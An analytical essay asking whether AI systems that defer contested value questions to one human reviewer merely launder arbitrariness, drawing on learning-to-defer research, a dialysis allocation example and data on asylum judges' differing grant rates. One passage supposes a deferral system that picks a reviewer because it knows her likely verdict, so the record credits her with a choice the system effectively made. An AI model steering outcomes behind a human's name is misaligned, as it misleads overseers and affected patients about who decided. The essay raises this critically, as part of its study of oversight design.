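# Whether Deferring Contested Value Questions to One Human Only Launders Arbitrariness

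## What it means to defer a contested value question to a person

Many automated decision systems decide only the cases they are fairly confident about and hand the rest to a person. This handover is called deferral, and the person who receives the case is called the reviewer. On large online platforms, for example, software filters out easily detectable violations and a team of moderators looks through the remaining posts. Researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for chest X-rays, in which a model sorts the images and a radiologist reads the doubtful ones.

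Deferring to a human reviewer clearly makes sense when the reviewer knows something the system does not, or is better at the job. The benefit is less clear for contested value questions, where informed and competent people agree about all the facts and still disagree about what should be done. If such a question goes to one reviewer, the answer may depend on who happened to be on shift, even though it is recorded as a reasoned decision by an accountable person. This leads to the objection that deferral only launders an arbitrary choice, by making a verdict that depended on the rota look as though it depended on the merits of the case. Whether the objection holds depends partly on how deferral works and what its designers assume.

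### One dialysis place, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one open dialysis place and two patients who need it. The first would gain more years of life from it, and the second has waited longer. Nobody disputes either fact. The hospital has ten trained reviewers with access to the same files. Six would give the place to the first patient and four to the second, so the split (the share p of qualified reviewers on one side) is 0.6. The AI system that manages the waiting list marks the case as uncertain and defers the decision to whoever is on duty.

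The example uses invented numbers to describe a real situation. More than a third of the kidney specialists who answered the survey in *Bedside rationing and moral distress in nephrologists in sub-Saharan Africa* had had to choose among patients for dialysis because there was not enough for everyone. At Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town, a committee allocated 148 places, according to *Disparities in dialysis allocation*. Seattle once gave the job to a committee of laypeople, an experiment that the *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, describes as unsatisfactory. Patients who discussed the allocation of donor kidneys in *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* cared about both considerations in the example, time on dialysis and long-term survival. The example differs importantly from Cape Town practice in that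 a single person decides.

### Two rules for handing over a case

The older design is abstention with a fixed penalty, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and the designer sets the penalty for deferring to a person at a number c between 0 and 1. For each case, the system estimates the chance that its best answer is wrong. That chance is also the expected penalty for answering, so the system defers when the chance exceeds c. If c is 0.1, the system needs to be 90% confident to answer, and a case on which it is 85% confident goes to a person.

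Nothing in this rule describes the person. The price is the same whether the case lands with a leading specialist or with somebody who is worse at it than the machine. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a design that takes the reviewer into account, and named it learning to defer. The system chooses its answers and its handovers together, so as to minimise the expected value of

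(1 − r) · loss(model answer, y) + r · loss(reviewer answer, y)

Here y is the correct label, the answer the system ought to give. The model answer is what the system would say, and the reviewer answer is what the person would say. The switch r is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms counts in each case. The loss is the penalty for an answer when the correct one is y. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. "Expected value" means the average over the cases the system will receive and the answers the reviewer would give.

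*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best possible system under the simple loss defers exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right, on a case with the given features, as the model's best answer. A model that is 70% likely to be right should keep a case if the reviewer would be right 60% of the time, even if 70% seems low. Madras and colleagues illustrate the point with a type of skin cancer that lacks the usual pigment. If the model is bad at spotting it and the doctor is worse, the model should answer anyway. Abstention is a special case of deferral in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input, so the second term is a constant.

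Both founding papers worked with one reviewer, while more recent work uses many and lets the group change. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give each expert a separate penalty, commonly 1 when that expert's answer differs from y and 0 otherwise, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the pool vary from one case to the next, since clinicians work in shifts and tire. Its system has to learn from being told only whether the option it chose was correct. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends deferral to experts the system never met in training, using a handful of past decisions from each, though the ten experts in its trials were simulations, each always correct on a fixed set of categories. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a queue, because reviewers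 can handle only a limited number of cases. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system selects both the expert and the information that expert will receive.

The reviewers in this literature have become much more like real staff, but each of these methods still scores people by whether they got the right answer, y.

### Why reviewers disagree

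If every case has a correct label, then when reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This idea came into machine learning from the way training data is made, in which annotators label examples and the agreed label becomes the "gold standard". *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this practice, including that competent annotators should agree and that any remaining disagreement shows either an ambiguous task or an unreliable annotator. Madras and colleagues similarly treated human inconsistency as error, simulating it by adding noise to the decision-maker's output for some groups of people.

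The presupposition is often fair. Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them lacks a fact. If a dialysis reviewer has not seen the scan that shows a failing heart, the remedy is to show them the scan. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system built on this remedy, in which the human always decides and the machine only selects what the human sees.

In other cases everyone has the same facts but some people are better at interpreting them, as when one doctor predicts survival more accurately than another. Statisticians have had a method for such cases since 1979. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) recounts how Dawid and Skene estimated the "true" label from several annotators' answers while allowing for their errors. The method makes sense if there is a truth to estimate, as there is for a survival prediction, which can eventually be checked against the patient's actual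 survival.

The six and the four in the dialysis case have read the same files and accept the same prognosis. They disagree about how much an extra year of life should count against an extra year of waiting, which no medical test can settle. The laundering objection concerns only this kind of disagreement, about values.

Research on annotators gives partial help in telling disagreement over values apart from the other two kinds in practice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset of online posts in which annotators chose a label, such as "hateful" or "offensive", and highlighted the words that justified it. If the disagreements came from careless reading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But the overlap between their highlights (the words both had marked, as a share of the words either had marked) averaged 0.586, against 0.568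 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

That is decent evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence about values, because two people can share a moral outlook and still draw the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places. Persistent disagreement doesn't settle the matter either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings, but their raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is hardly a moral question. Real disputes probably combine differences in values with other causes, such as disagreement about facts. The dialysis example stipulates that those other causes are absent, so a hospital that wanted to apply the argument to its own reviewers would first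 have to check that they agree on the facts.

### What the correct label could be

Both designs need a y. For the dialysis case it is not clear where one would come from.

When people disagree about a label, the majority's choice is usually treated as correct. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on tweets that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had collected for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. At least three crowd workers had coded each tweet as hate speech, as merely offensive, or as neither. Mozannar and Sontag then simulated a reviewer who gave the majority's label, which they called the "correct label", with a set probability, 90% in one version, and otherwise answered at random. Majorities coded 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but only 1.3% were coded that way unanimously, so roughly three in four of the hate speech labels had at least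 one dissenter. Some of the labels may have been careless mistakes, since Davidson and colleagues thought coders had probably skimmed certain tweets that seemed to be wrongly labelled as hate speech. In other cases the dissenter may have had a considered view, and a reviewer who shared it would have been counted as wrong.

Under the same convention, the correct label for the dialysis place is "first patient", and four of the ten reviewers are wrong. A model that had learned to predict the majority would always match that label, while the reviewer on duty would miss it four times in ten. Taken at face value, then, the majority label gives the model no reason to defer and supports letting it decide.

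It also matters who makes up the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the annotation literature, reports that changing the composition of the jury altered 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) examined what happens when the people who receive the deferred cases also supply the training labels, which is fairly common where no independent answer key exists. In their model, for example, 60% of the experts might be biased against one group and the other 40% against another, with each expert right only half the time about the group they are biased against. If the system starts by picking one expert at random, it is right 80% of the time about the better-treated group and 70% about the other. The researchers proved that further training on the experts' own verdicts does not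 shrink this gap. The result concerns competence, because the biased experts are factually wrong, but the mechanism does not depend on that. Each round of training gives more weight to experts who agree with the aggregated verdict and less to those who do not, so it would reduce the weight of the four reviewers who care most about waiting time just as it would for four who could not read a chart.

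Alternatively, y could be one annotator's view, with each past case labeled with the verdict of the single reviewer who handled it. Suppose 60% of the verdicts in cases like this one favor the first patient. The system's best guess then has a 40% chance of error, so an abstaining system with any c below 0.4 will hand the case over. Under learning to defer, the system should keep the case, because always guessing "first patient" matches the recorded verdict 60% of the time, while a reviewer drawn at random from the same group would match it only 52% of the time. The two standard designs therefore differ on whether to call a human, for reasons unrelated to which patient has the better claim.

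Recording no label might be the honest choice, but then the formula has nothing to compute. Dang and colleagues write that without a common standard, deferral would be "ill-posed", because "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth". Their mathematics does permit a random label if one fixed distribution generates it, but a label drawn sixty–forty from the reviewers' verdicts again gives the view of a single annotator. People who build datasets can leave an item unlabelled. Davidson and colleagues assigned no label to tweets without a majority, and *JABER* (2026), a system for checking the quality of labels, can close an item as "Unresolved". A hospital cannot leave the question open for long, because the place stands empty and both patients wait until it chooses one of them.

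Some methods preserve the disagreement among reviewers instead of deleting it. One method records the full spread of opinion, such as a sixty–forty split, and scores a model on how closely it predicts that spread. This describes the reviewers accurately but does not settle which patient gets the place. Another method allows several correct answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) does this for tasks in which a rater could reasonably endorse more than one option. If both patients count as correct answers, neither the system nor the reviewer can choose wrongly, and they differ only in the cost of the reviewer's time.

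Deferral reliably comes out ahead under only one remaining definition, in which y is whatever the reviewer on duty says. The reviewer's loss is then zero in every case by definition, and the system should defer whenever it cannot predict the verdict. This can happen in the closed pipelines that Keswani and colleagues describe, where the verdict on a case sent to only one person can go back into the training data as the true label. The correct answer can then change from the first patient on Monday to the second on Tuesday because a different reviewer is on duty.

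## The objection, premise by premise

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, raised the worry early when he asked whether the rightness of automated decisions should rest on "the lottery of which human reviewer one gets". Most of his essay, though, is about how little power reviewers have. His main example is content moderators at social networks, who tick boxes under strict instructions and carry responsibility for a process they did not design. The two complaints are in tension, since reviewers who follow a strict script have little room to differ from one another. The lottery matters most where reviewers use their own judgment, as the dialysis reviewers do.

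Lawyers had noticed something similar in courts much earlier. American federal appeals courts pick the three judges for a case at random, and Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, complained that winning depends too much on which judges are drawn. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, noted that courts punish a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin, yet assign cases by lottery to judges who differ in ability and outlook. The lottery therefore settles some of the outcomes anyway.

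For an AI system that defers contested value questions, the argument goes like this:

1. Qualified reviewers would decide the case differently from one another.
2. The process that assigns the reviewer has nothing to do with the merits of the case.
3. So the verdict depends on something irrelevant to the merits.
4. The record presents the verdict as one accountable person's judgment on the merits.
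5. Deferral therefore changes how the choice looks and not how it relates to reasons.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims. Steps 3 and 5 follow from them, if the argument works.

### What each step claims

Step 1 is about how different reviewers would decide the same case, which mostly goes unobserved. Only one reviewer decides the dialysis case, so nobody finds out what the other nine would have done. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* defines inconsistency as the probability that two judges would decide the same case differently. Plaintiffs' overall success rates don't reveal this probability, because two judges who each favor plaintiffs half the time might agree on every case or on none.

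Fischman also distinguishes inconsistency from error, where an error is a decision that conflicts with what the law requires. He imagines a court with two judges who get every case wrong in the same way. If a third judge who gets every case right joins them, inconsistency rises but error falls. So agreement among reviewers isn't worth much by itself. If a hospital hired only people who cared about life-years, step 1 would be false there and the objection would no longer apply, but that agreement wouldn't make its patients any better off.

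Step 2 requires only that the way cases are assigned have no connection with either patient's claim, so a fully predictable rota satisfies it as well as a lottery does. American immigration courts, for example, assign cases by rotation through a list of judges. The step fails if a hospital sends each case to the person best suited to it. It also fails if people manipulate the assignment, like the litigants Samaha describes who filed several complaints about one dispute and then dropped the ones that had gone to unsympathetic judges.

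For contested value questions, step 2 still largely applies to the newer deferral systems, even though they too seem to avoid it by choosing among several experts according to the features of the case. Suppose the system has learned that one reviewer nearly always favors the patient with more years to gain, and it picks her for that reason. The system has then more or less chosen the verdict itself, although the record attributes it to her.

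Step 3 is true if it means that the rota makes a difference to the verdict, but false if it means that nothing else does. One could object that chance never affects the verdict, because the rota only selects a person, who then decides on the merits. Samaha considers a version of this reply for courts and finds it limited, because anyone who cares about consequences cannot ignore the effect on outcomes merely because the draw happened "in another room". That seems right, but a verdict that depends on the rota can also depend on the merits. If the first patient stood to gain twenty more years instead of two, nine of the ten reviewers might choose her, and the rota would matter much less.

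Nobody has to lie for step 4 to hold. The record gives the reviewer's name and reasons, which may both be genuine, but it omits that four colleagues would have decided the other way. A reader will naturally assume that the reasons settled the matter. This is also the easiest step to remove, since the hospital could record the split, or at least say that the reviewer was chosen by rota.

### What "only" adds, and where the replies aim

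According to step 5, deferral doesn't change how the choice relates to reasons. The charge that deferral *only* launders arbitrariness is stronger, because it implies that deferral has no other benefit either. A defender can therefore defeat the charge by naming one thing of value that deferral adds, even while admitting that the verdict depends on the rota and that the record hides this.

Samaha accepts that assigning judges by lottery randomises some verdicts, but he defends the practice because it shares out the best judges fairly among litigants, preserves the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, and lets researchers measure how much judges differ. A hospital could similarly say that its rota gives every patient the same chance of getting its best reviewer. That would be a real benefit, although it would not give the losing patient any better reason for having lost.

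The four main replies to the objection aim at different points in it:

- **Responsibility.** A named reviewer has to give reasons and can face questions about them. If that obligation affects how she decides, then deferral does change how the choice relates to reasons, and step 5 is false.
- **Local context.** The reviewer may know things about the patients that the system does not. If colleagues with the same knowledge would agree with her, step 1 is false. If she got the case because of what she knows, step 2 is false.
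- **Legitimacy.** A person may have a right to decide even when others would have decided differently. Someone who gives this reply can accept all five steps and reject only the word "only".
- **Human authorship.** It may matter that a person made the choice and a machine did not, whichever patient got the place. This too is compatible with all five steps.

One can challenge the move to step 3 more directly by arguing that the comparison with chance is wrong because a reviewer, unlike a coin, acts on reasons. Whether this challenge succeeds depends on what "arbitrary" means. How often the rota changes the result is a separate question, which one can answer by calculation.

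### How much of a lottery it is

If a fraction p of a large pool of reviewers favors one patient and the rest favor the other, two reviewers drawn independently will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is because they can disagree in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p). In the dialysis case, p = 0.6, so the probability is 0.48. Two tosses of a fair coin differ with probability 0.50, so the reviewers are hardly more consistent than the coin.

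| Split p | Two reviewers disagree | Majority answer matches a random reviewer | One random reviewer matches another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula allows the same reviewer to be picked twice, which makes little difference in a large pool. In a hospital with ten reviewers, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 53%. A patient who asked for a second opinion from a different reviewer would get a different answer slightly more often than if the hospital had tossed a coin for each answer.

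At p = 0.9 the rate of disagreement is only 0.18, so calling the process a coin toss would be an exaggeration. But the rota still matters, because about a hundred in a thousand such cases would go against the view that nine in ten reviewers hold.

From the outside, then, deferral to whoever is on duty works like a weighted lottery. The hospital could put ten slips in a box, six with the first patient's name and four with the second's, and draw one. Each patient would have the same chance as under a rota equally likely to assign any of the ten reviewers. Governments have used weighted lotteries too. Samaha mentions Georgia's land lottery of 1832, which doubled the chances of veterans, orphans and heads of families, among others. The hospital's weights are a by-product of hiring, whereas Georgia's were chosen deliberately.

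The equivalence holds for a single case but starts to break down over many. Each draw from the box is independent, whereas a reviewer who favors life-years on Monday morning will probably favor them again that afternoon. Patients whose cases arrive on the same shift therefore tend to win or lose together, and someone who knew the reviewers and the rota could predict the results. The mix of slips in the box would also have to change for every case, because the split depends on the merits. "Effectively random" is therefore a matter of degree, since the merits set the odds and the rota determines the outcome for each patient.

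The same arithmetic shows why accuracy is a poor defense of deferral here. A machine that always gives the majority answer matches one random reviewer's verdict with probability p, which is the earlier figure of 60%. A second reviewer matches if both reviewers choose the first patient or both choose the second, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², the earlier figure of 52%.

The machine's advantage is (2p − 1)(1 − p), where p is the majority's share. This is never negative, so on this measure deferral can tie with the majority answer but cannot beat it. They tie only when the reviewers split evenly or all agree. The machine's lead is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points.

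The result changes if the reviewer has information the machine lacks. Suppose the machine's 0.6 is an average over two equally common kinds of case that it can't tell apart. In one kind, 95% of reviewers would choose the first patient after meeting both patients, and in the other only 25% would. The machine still matches reviewers 60% of the time by always naming the first patient. A reviewer who has met the patients matches an equally well-informed colleague 90.5% of the time in one kind of case and 62.5% in the other. That averages 76.5%, so deferral is now more accurate. Without such extra information, a designer who wants to defer contested value questions has to justify it by something other than accuracy in this sense.

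### Why a good system might look random

Reviewers see only the cases left after the system has handled those that were easy for it, so a disagreement rate of 0.48 is less alarming than it would be across all of a hospital's decisions. Katz and Sandroni (2025), in *The Judging Game*, argue that court cases are filtered in a similar way, and that this can make the rulings of competent and mostly impartial judges look just like coin tosses or political bias.

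The filtering is called the selection effect. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in the working-paper version of *The Judging Game*, explain it with a model of a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $10,000. In an easy case, the arguments clearly favor one side, and both sides know that a judge who reads them will see it. If the plaintiff has the better case, she expects to gain $90,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose $110,000. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off than a trial would, so they settle.

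In a hard case the arguments balance, including those from policy and morality, so a judge who reads them ends up with the opinion she started with. She follows any slight leaning she had, and otherwise she in effect picks at random. Even hard cases settle when the two sides expect the same result, but they go to court when the sides disagree about the judge. For example, a plaintiff convinced that the judge leans her way will not accept less than $90,000, while a defendant who thinks the odds are even will not pay more than $60,000.

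The judge dislikes mistakes but also dislikes unnecessary work. If judges always read the arguments, only hard cases reach them and the reading never changes a ruling, so a judge might as well skip it. But once litigants know that judges skip the reading, easy cases become worth taking to court too, since the side with the weaker case might win. Judges then start getting easy cases wrong, which gives them a reason to read again. Katz and Sandroni call this the paradox of open methods.

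The way out is a mixed equilibrium, a balance in which judges read the arguments only some of the time, some easy cases go to court, and nobody gains by changing their behavior. The model gives the probability that a judge reads the arguments as

1 − 4 × (cost of litigation ÷ amount at stake)

With the figures above, this is 0.6. Surprisingly, the formula does not include the judge's effort in reading. If reading became less of a burden, judges would be keener to do it, but litigants would respond by settling more of their easy cases, which would remove the judges' extra reason to read. The share of easy cases among those that reach court would change, however. When few judges are biased, that share is 2 × (burden of reading ÷ judge's loss from a mistake).

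A court that makes fewer avoidable mistakes can look more random, as an example with invented numbers shows. Assume that nearly all judges are unbiased and that most disputes are easy to begin with. If a mistake bothers a judge five times as much as the reading does, 40% of the cases in court are easy. She decides 76% of her cases at random, either because she skipped the reading or because it didn't help, and she makes an avoidable mistake, meaning she gets an easy case wrong, in 8% of all her cases. If a mistake bothers her twenty times as much as the reading does, only 10% of the cases in court are easy. She then decides 94% of her cases at random and makes an avoidable mistake in 2% of them all.

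Sandroni told Kellogg Insight, in *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025), that "the more arbitrariness, the better the system is", but added that he was not advising judges to flip coins. He compared a good court to a company that solves most problems before they reach the chief executive.

However, his slogan is stronger than the model supports. When litigation is expensive and reading takes a lot of effort, unbiased judges also rule mostly at random, and they make many avoidable mistakes. A very good court would be expected to rule nearly at random, but some bad courts do too, so an observer would also need to know the rate of mistakes to tell them apart. Katz and Sandroni also present the model as an account of what rational judges should do under certain conditions, and do not claim that real judges decide every case this way.

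They plausibly explain how such rulings come to look reasoned. A judge with a balanced case doesn't want to decide it by lot, so she keeps looking for a decisive reason. At some point one side happens to seem stronger, and she rules for it. On another day, a different reason might have tipped her the other way. The decision doesn't feel random to her because she worked hard to find her reason, and her written opinion can draw on the winning side's arguments. If some dialysis reviewers decide like this, step 4 of the objection holds even for the most conscientious of them.

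### What carries over to a machine that filters cases

A system that keeps the cases it is confident about and defers the rest also removes easy cases. Suppose it handles a thousand cases, of which 900 have a split of 0.98 and 100 have a split of 0.6, and it defers the 100. Two reviewers would disagree on about 8% of the full thousand and on 48% of the deferred cases. A perfect filter would produce roughly the second figure, so it isn't evidence that the reviewers are careless or badly chosen. For the same reason, it doesn't represent the hospital's decisions in general, just as Fischman warns that litigated cases do not represent all disputes.

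The model's two kinds of judge also help in thinking about the dialysis reviewers. Perhaps six of them firmly favor the first patient and four firmly favor the second. Or perhaps two firmly favor the first patient and the other eight can't decide and pick at random. The first patient has a 60% chance either way.

Other parts of the model do not carry over. Easy cases leave the courts because both sides agree to settle them. When a machine keeps a case, it decides the case without the patients' agreement, and they might not think the case was easy.

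The machine's uncertainty is also a less reliable sign of a balanced case than the failure of two sides to settle. It may be uncertain because it has seen few patients of that type, and a reviewer might find the answer obvious. The deferred cases will then include both contested and merely unfamiliar ones. Conversely, a machine trained to predict the majority's answer may be very confident about a contested question and never defer it.

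The biggest difference is that litigants adapt to how judges behave, while a machine with a fixed rule sends the same cases whether or not the reviewers read them. When judges stop reading, litigants take advantage by bringing easy cases, which give the judges a reason to start again. If the dialysis reviewers began choosing on instinct, no flood of easy cases would follow. Their verdicts on the contested cases would look much as before, and their mistakes on the unfamiliar ones could go unnoticed for a long time. Near-random verdicts are therefore weaker evidence of a healthy system here than in court. A hospital could get better evidence by mixing a few cases with clear answers in among the deferred ones and checking whether its reviewers got them right.

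## How much verdicts depend on who decides

The dialysis example assumes that six of the ten reviewers would choose one patient and four the other. Real disagreement is harder to measure, because usually only one person decides each case and nobody learns what the others would have decided. Researchers can compare the decisions of people whose cases come from the same pool, or they can ask many people to decide identical cases. Some of the largest comparisons of the first kind come from the American asylum system.

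### Asylum judges in the same building

Applicants for asylum must show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied decisions at all four levels of the asylum system. Asylum officers interview people who come forward on their own. Immigration judges hear most of the claims that officers don't grant, and those of people the government is already trying to deport. Applicants who lose can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court of appeals. The data covered 133,000 decisions by 884 officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board and 4,215 by the courts of appeals.

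The officers and immigration judges are the closest parallel to a reviewer on duty, since one person makes the decision (although a supervisor checks each officer's decision before it goes out). To compare like with like, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues looked at judges in the same court who were deciding claims from the same country. The gaps in the four largest courts were enormous:

| Court | Applicants from | Court's average grant rate | Strictest judge | Most generous judge |
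|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Albania | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| Miami | Colombia | 30% | 5% | 88% |
| San Francisco | India | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | China | 36% | 9% | 81% |

Luck in a small number of cases can't explain these figures. The two Los Angeles judges heard 117 and 118 Chinese applicants. One asylum officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none. An officer granting claims at that office's average rate would have granted about 41.

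Comparing the two most extreme judges in a court is bound to show a large gap, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted outliers. They defined an outlier as someone whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below the average for the same office or court. The average for Colombians in Miami was 30%, so a judge there was an outlier with a rate below 15% or above 45%, and half the judges were. In the eight regional asylum offices, between 2% and 51% of officers were outliers when all the countries whose nationals often win asylum were combined.

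This measure counts officers as outliers more readily in offices with low grant rates. Where the average is 62%, an outlier is an officer who grants below 31% or above 93%, but where it is 26%, the limits are 13% and 39%. The most consistent office averaged 62% and the least consistent 26%, so the contrast between them is partly an artefact of the measure. However, a third office also averaged 26%, and only 18% of its officers were outliers, so some offices really were more consistent than others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that training, supervision and quality checks may be the reason. It seems that verdicts made by individuals don't have to depend heavily on who decides.

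### The newest figures

Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same city. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit research center that obtains and publishes court records, reported rates for the six years to August 2025 in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In San Francisco, the strictest judge granted 4.8% of claims and the most generous granted 97.1%. In New York the figures were 2.6% and 92.4%, and in Boston, Sacramento and Arlington the lowest and highest rates were at least 84 percentage points apart.

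A court with more judges is more likely to include an unusual one. According to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), San Francisco had 50 judges with at least a hundred decisions each and New York had 79. But size does not explain everything, since Miami's 34 judges were all within 29 points of one another, while El Paso's five were spread over 66. Twelve of the 48 courts in TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, which covers 2010 to 2016, had gaps of less than 10 points, although they accounted for only about 9% of the decisions.

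Denial rates have risen since those figures came out. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of claims in June 2026, and that 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Even among the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

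This complicates the six-year comparisons, because one judge may have heard most of her cases in a generous year and another in a strict one, and part of the gap between their grant rates could come from that difference in timing. The recent strictness also limits how much judges can disagree. The national grant rate in June 2026 was 5.5%, and two judges who each grant 5.5% of claims can disagree on at most 11% of them, even if both are denying good claims.

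### Whether the judges saw comparable cases

All of these comparisons assume that judges in the same court get roughly the same mix of cases. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least for the earlier period. The asylum offices' procedures manual called for random assignment, and immigration court administrators distributed cases to even out workloads, without regard to the merits. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues list some exceptions. Particular judges might handle cases involving unaccompanied children, for instance, and a case that came back to a court generally returned to its previous judge. The cases reserved for particular judges were a very small share of the total.

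TRAC is more cautious about recent years. It describes random assignment as something the court agency claims, and warns that more judges now have specialized dockets, meaning they hear one type of case. The type of case can matter a great deal. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, covering 2016 to 2021, describes a judge who denied 27% of claims in New York's main immigration court and 82% after she moved to the city's court for detained immigrants. Another judge's denial rate went from 14% in San Francisco to 95% in Cleveland. The typical judge who changed courts had denial rates about 9 points apart, but these extreme examples show that rates can differ by 55 or even 80 points without a change of judge.

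Chance is a smaller worry because TRAC only reports on judges with at least a hundred asylum decisions. With a hundred cases and a true grant rate of 50%, luck would typically move the observed rate by about 5 points. The comparisons in *Refugee Roulette* are better evidence that judges themselves differ, since they hold the applicants' nationality constant and mostly avoid the problem of specialized dockets. TRAC's newer figures show that big gaps persist, but are less reliable for estimating how much of each gap is due to the judge.

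### From grant rates to disagreement

Neither source has data on two judges deciding the same case. But if two judges see the same mix of cases, the difference between their grant rates is the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree.

Samaha cites a 2006 article by Alexander in which the asylum grant rates of New York immigration judges ranged from 5% to 90%. If the judges at the two extremes decided the same hundred cases at those rates, the strict judge would grant 5 and the generous judge 90. They would disagree on at least 85 cases, even if the generous judge granted all five that the strict judge did. They would disagree on as many as 95 if the strict judge granted asylum only to people the generous judge turned down.

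By Fischman's general rule, two judges who grant shares a and b of the same cases disagree on at least the difference between a and b, and on at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. For the extreme pairs in the table above, the minimum disagreement ranges from 72% of cases in Los Angeles to 91% of Albanian cases in New York.

The 85% figure does not show how often a typical pair of New York judges disagreed. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges with grant rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. The judges at 10% and 60% must disagree on at least half the cases. Two judges picked at random would disagree, on average, on between 21% and 50.5% of cases.

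The gap between the extremes does put a lower bound on how often the choice of judge *could* matter. If one judge grants 90% of cases and another grants 5%, then at least 85% of cases have at least one judge on each side. Step 1 of the laundering objection, that qualified reviewers would decide the case differently, holds for all of those cases in the weak sense that somebody would dissent. But many of them may have had only a single dissenter, so the judges weren't necessarily split anywhere near six to four. The 2p(1 − p) formula for disagreement requires the split on each case, which can't be worked out from grant rates.

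A large gap in grant rates also proves disagreement, but judges with equal rates may still disagree about which cases to grant. Fischman measured how much disagreement a gap can miss using the US Supreme Court, where all the justices normally vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. These rates imply disagreement on at least 33% of cases and at most 91%. They actually disagreed on 41%. Ginsburg usually took the liberal side when they disagreed, but Thomas did in 4% of all cases.

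Refugee cases in Canada suggest that the hidden part can be larger. Cases there can go through two rounds, and *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) used the second-round judge's decision as a check on the first. Judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed on 13% of them. Another version of *Judicial Errors* put disagreement at at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods.

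Only 14% of the appeals succeeded on average, and even two judges who each approved a random 14% would disagree on only about 24%. The 17% is a minimum, so the Canadian judges could have been nearly that inconsistent or appreciably more consistent.

### What the judges disagree about

None of this shows whether the judges differ in their values. Deciding an asylum claim requires judging whether the applicant is telling the truth and whether her story, if true, would meet the legal standard. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected credibility to produce more disagreement, since it is harder to assess. One office was very consistent overall, but 15 of its 39 officers were outliers on Indian claims. The researchers suggest that those officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India or how much fraud there was among Indian applicants, which are both questions of fact.

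The legal standard also leaves plenty of room for judgment. Keith, Holmes and Miller (2013), in *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges*, describe both the facts and the law in asylum cases as vague, with judges having to work out what terms such as "persecution" and "well-founded fear" mean in each case. A judge's values could easily affect those interpretations, and they can also affect a ruling on credibility without being stated. Suppose two judges both think an applicant is 50% likely to be telling the truth. One grants asylum because wrongly deporting the applicant might lead to their death, while the other refuses because successful false claims weaken public support for genuine refugees. They disagree about which mistake is worse, but the second judge may write only that the applicant was not credible.

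The judges' gender and work history may explain some of the variation. In *Refugee Roulette*, female immigration judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, while those who had worked there for eleven years or more granted 31.3%. Former staff of non-governmental organizations, many of whom had defended immigrants or poor people, granted 55.4%, compared with 41.1% for other judges.

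Female judges were more likely to have worked for such organizations and less likely to have come from enforcement, but the difference between the sexes remained among judges with similar careers. It also remained in a regression analysis that held the study's other variables constant.

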